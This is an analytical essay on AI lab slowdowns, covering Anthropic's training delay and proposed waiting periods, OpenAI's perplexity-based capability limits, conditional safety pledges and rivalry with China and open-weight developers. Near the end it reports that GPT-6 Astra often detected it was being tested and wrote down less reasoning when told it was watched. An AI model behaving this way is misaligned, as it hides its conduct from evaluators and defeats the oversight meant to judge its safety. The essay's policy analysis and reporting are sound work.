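Outsiders can't easily confirm the training delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks refining them anyway. The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. In it, the company told investors on 26 October that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and a false statement there would have exposed it to legal risk.

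### Waiting before a model builds its successor

Anthropic has also begun an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff may use that model for safety work but not for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a qualified agency could extend. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would give people time to study each model before it helps to build the next.

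A fixed wait has little effect on slow research and a large effect on fast research. If a laboratory could do nothing towards the next model while it waited, then

time between models = waiting period + time to build a successor

| Time to build a successor | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 1.1 times as long | 1.5 times as long |
| 30 days | 1.5 times as long | 4 times as long |
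| 7 days | 3 times as long | 14 times as long |

With a 90-day wait, a laboratory could produce at most about four generations a year, however capable its models became. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26, so the trial would hardly restrain a runaway loop. Laboratories could keep using the previous model during the wait, so either rule would slow them less than shown in the table.

The rule would apply to the laboratory but not to others with a similar model, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it for AI research the same day. With a full lead of five to seven months, the leader could wait 90 days and still use each model for research two to four months before the public could download its equal. But Anthropic's lead over Moonshot AI itself may be only about 93 days, and a 90-day wait that only Anthropic obeyed would use up nearly all of it.

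The exemption for safety work could also become a loophole, because learning how a model reasons may make it safer and also suggest how to make it more capable. Amodei thinks an outside evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches notes that he doesn't mention anyone checking Anthropic's own 14 days.

### What Google and OpenAI did

Google kept releasing models. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a weak source that reposts other outlets' articles. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an Artificial Analysis index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". The releases don't show whether Google delayed any training, but there is no public sign that it did.

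In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It says the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. On 6 September, before the pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

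If OpenAI lost about as much time in the autumn as Anthropic did in the winter, the two delays roughly cancel out, and both companies lose ground mainly to Google and the open-weight developers.

### Limits on capability instead of time

In November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on levels of capability that nobody will exceed until safety methods improve. He would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

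log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's figures, where lower is better. The third column converts them into the probability a model typically gives to the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What appeared |
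|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Small improvements in prediction have come with large new abilities that OpenAI didn't foresee. Pachocki warns that AI could produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027. Under his proposal, developers would stop at a first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He hasn't proposed a number for the limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

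Pachocki admits that perplexity has several weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* lists. Developers test on different texts, so their figures aren't directly comparable, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. More seriously, letting a model reason at length makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. A laboratory could therefore stop pretraining at the limit and keep making its models more dangerous by other means. Perplexity still has an advantage over computing power, the usual basis for such limits. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus of METR, who points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on computing power alone would miss.

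A shared capability limit would also hurt the leader more than a shared waiting period. The leader keeps its lead if every laboratory waits 90 days, but under a capability limit it has to stop first while the others catch up. Unless researchers reach the monitoring milestone within a few months, the leader will lose its whole lead over the companies that signed, and then fall behind any that didn't.

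OpenAI seems aware of the problem. In its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, it called for shared standards so that progress does not put "those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint, *People must remain in control of future*).

### Promises that depend on rivals

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets its safety rules, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, introduced in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

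A laboratory might commit to pause only if it has a clear lead, on the reasoning that a pause in second place leaves a less careful competitor in front and makes nobody safer. But if several laboratories adopt this condition and are only weeks apart, none of them has to pause, however dangerous their models are. A laboratory that wants to be able to pause also has a reason to race ahead first.

OpenAI added a related clause in 2025, saying it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). With both clauses in force, the least careful developer near the frontier can weaken the others' promises, and that developer might well be one that publishes its weights.

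Anthropic deserves some credit for its November delay. If American laboratories are as close together as Amodei says, the company may have had no significant lead, and its policy might not have required it to stop.

### Does slowing down hand the frontier to someone else?

Amodei himself opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, gives numbers for a similar argument. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if the more careful laboratory moves quickly and only a 60% chance if somebody else gets there first. If a delay has a 10% chance of costing the careful laboratory its lead, it has to raise that laboratory's own odds from 80% to just over 82% to be worthwhile:

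0.9 × 82.2% + 0.1 × 60% ≈ 80%

If the chance of losing the lead is 50%, a delay that made success certain would only break even. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a short delay can make sense when a long one doesn't. The calculation also depends on knowing which laboratory is the careful one, and each laboratory probably believes that it is.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos gives some idea of how holding back a model affects a laboratory's business. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in cyber skills during that period, so holding Mythos back did not keep such skills out of other companies' models. But Anthropic's business kept growing rapidly, which suggests that a laboratory can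 give up months and remain among the leaders.

For a longer slowdown to hold, the American and Chinese governments would also have to agree to it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Donald Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei's answer is to lengthen the American lead. He supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, better protection against model theft, and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If these measures raised the lead over China from six months to nine, a six-week delay would use up 15% of it instead of 23%. They would not restrict Amazon or any other American company that publishes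 weights, though Congress could cover those companies in the same law.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is bigger than Amodei suggests, because a country that can follow closely might still struggle to advance the frontier by itself. This is plausible for laboratories that rely on distillation. It is less reassuring about misuse, since a follower can publish a dangerous model without passing the leader.

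### Who gains from the rules?

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for frontier laboratories let companies with many lawyers write the terms and keep others out. He also objects that Amodei says much about making AI trustworthy but nothing about the officials who could shut it down. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was harsher in October 2025, accusing Anthropic's Jack Clark of "regulatory capture" through fear. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Clark and Amodei are sincere in their beliefs about the technology.

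Sincere people can still propose rules that help their own company. Testing, embedded evaluators and a 90-day wait would cost Anthropic little relative to the $81 billion it raised in its stock-market listing, while a new company near the frontier would have to meet the same requirements with far less money. The suspicion of self-interest is strengthened by a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress and that leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation, and allowed only the Commerce Department to ask a judge to stop a model. An Anthropic employee soon said the company would revise the part about state rules, and Amodei now says states should mostly be free to go further than federal law.

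However, the waiting period would apply only at or near the frontier, so it would not protect Anthropic from its cheapest competitors. Open-weight developers some months behind might escape it and get closer to the frontier. A company that only wanted to keep out competition would probably have chosen a rule that burdened those developers more. Congress could reduce the advantage to incumbents by paying for the tests and exempting laboratories well below the frontier.

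### Is six weeks long enough?

Six weeks is enough time for some security work. According to Profile, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, is replacing outside suppliers' services with its own software, and has built isolated computing environments to keep people and programs away from its weights. Anthropic began some of this work before the delay. Engineers can list and finish such tasks, and the work makes the lead harder to steal.

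Alignment work is much harder to fit into a short lead. Anthropic has moved dozens of specialists to safety work in recent months and is moving over 100 more, but new staff need time to become useful. Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is about 12% of one year and 6% of two. His high figure for the lead over China is one year, so Anthropic would have to use all of it to gain even the shorter period.

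OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra also suggests that time alone may not help. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. According to 80,000 Hours, the outside testers found that Astra could tell it was in a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. More weeks of the same tests would probably have left the testers just as uncertain.

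Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve, and doubts that AI's help with safety research will keep up with its help with pretraining. His proposal at least ties the end of a pause to a better method. Anthropic ends its delay when it is satisfied, and it hasn't published a test that outsiders could use to judge whether it should be.
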